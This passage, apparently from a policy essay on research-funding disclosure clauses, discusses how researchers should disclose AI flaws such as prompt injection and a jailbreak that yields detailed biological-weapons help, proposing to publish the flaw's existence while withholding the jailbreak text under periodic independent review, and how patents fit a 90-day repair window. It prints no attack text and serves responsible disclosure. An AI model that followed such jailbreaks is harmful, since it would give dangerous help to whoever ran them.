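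The hardest cases are flaws that developers may never fully fix. Prompt injection is probably one, and a jailbreak that gives detailed help with biological weapons could remain dangerous long after September. Forcing researchers to publish the exact text of such a jailbreak would be reckless. But when the extension ended, the clause could still require them to publish that the flaw exists, which models it affects and how the developer responded. The funder could let them withhold the text for longer if an independent reviewer confirmed every six months that the jailbreak still worked and could cause serious harm.

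The clause should treat patents separately, because a patent application is not a reason to keep a flaw secret. A funder could allow up to 30 days for filing, concurrent with the 90 days for repair, so that patenting would not add to the delay. In the example, the university would have filed by 16 March, well before the researchers were free to publish the attack.
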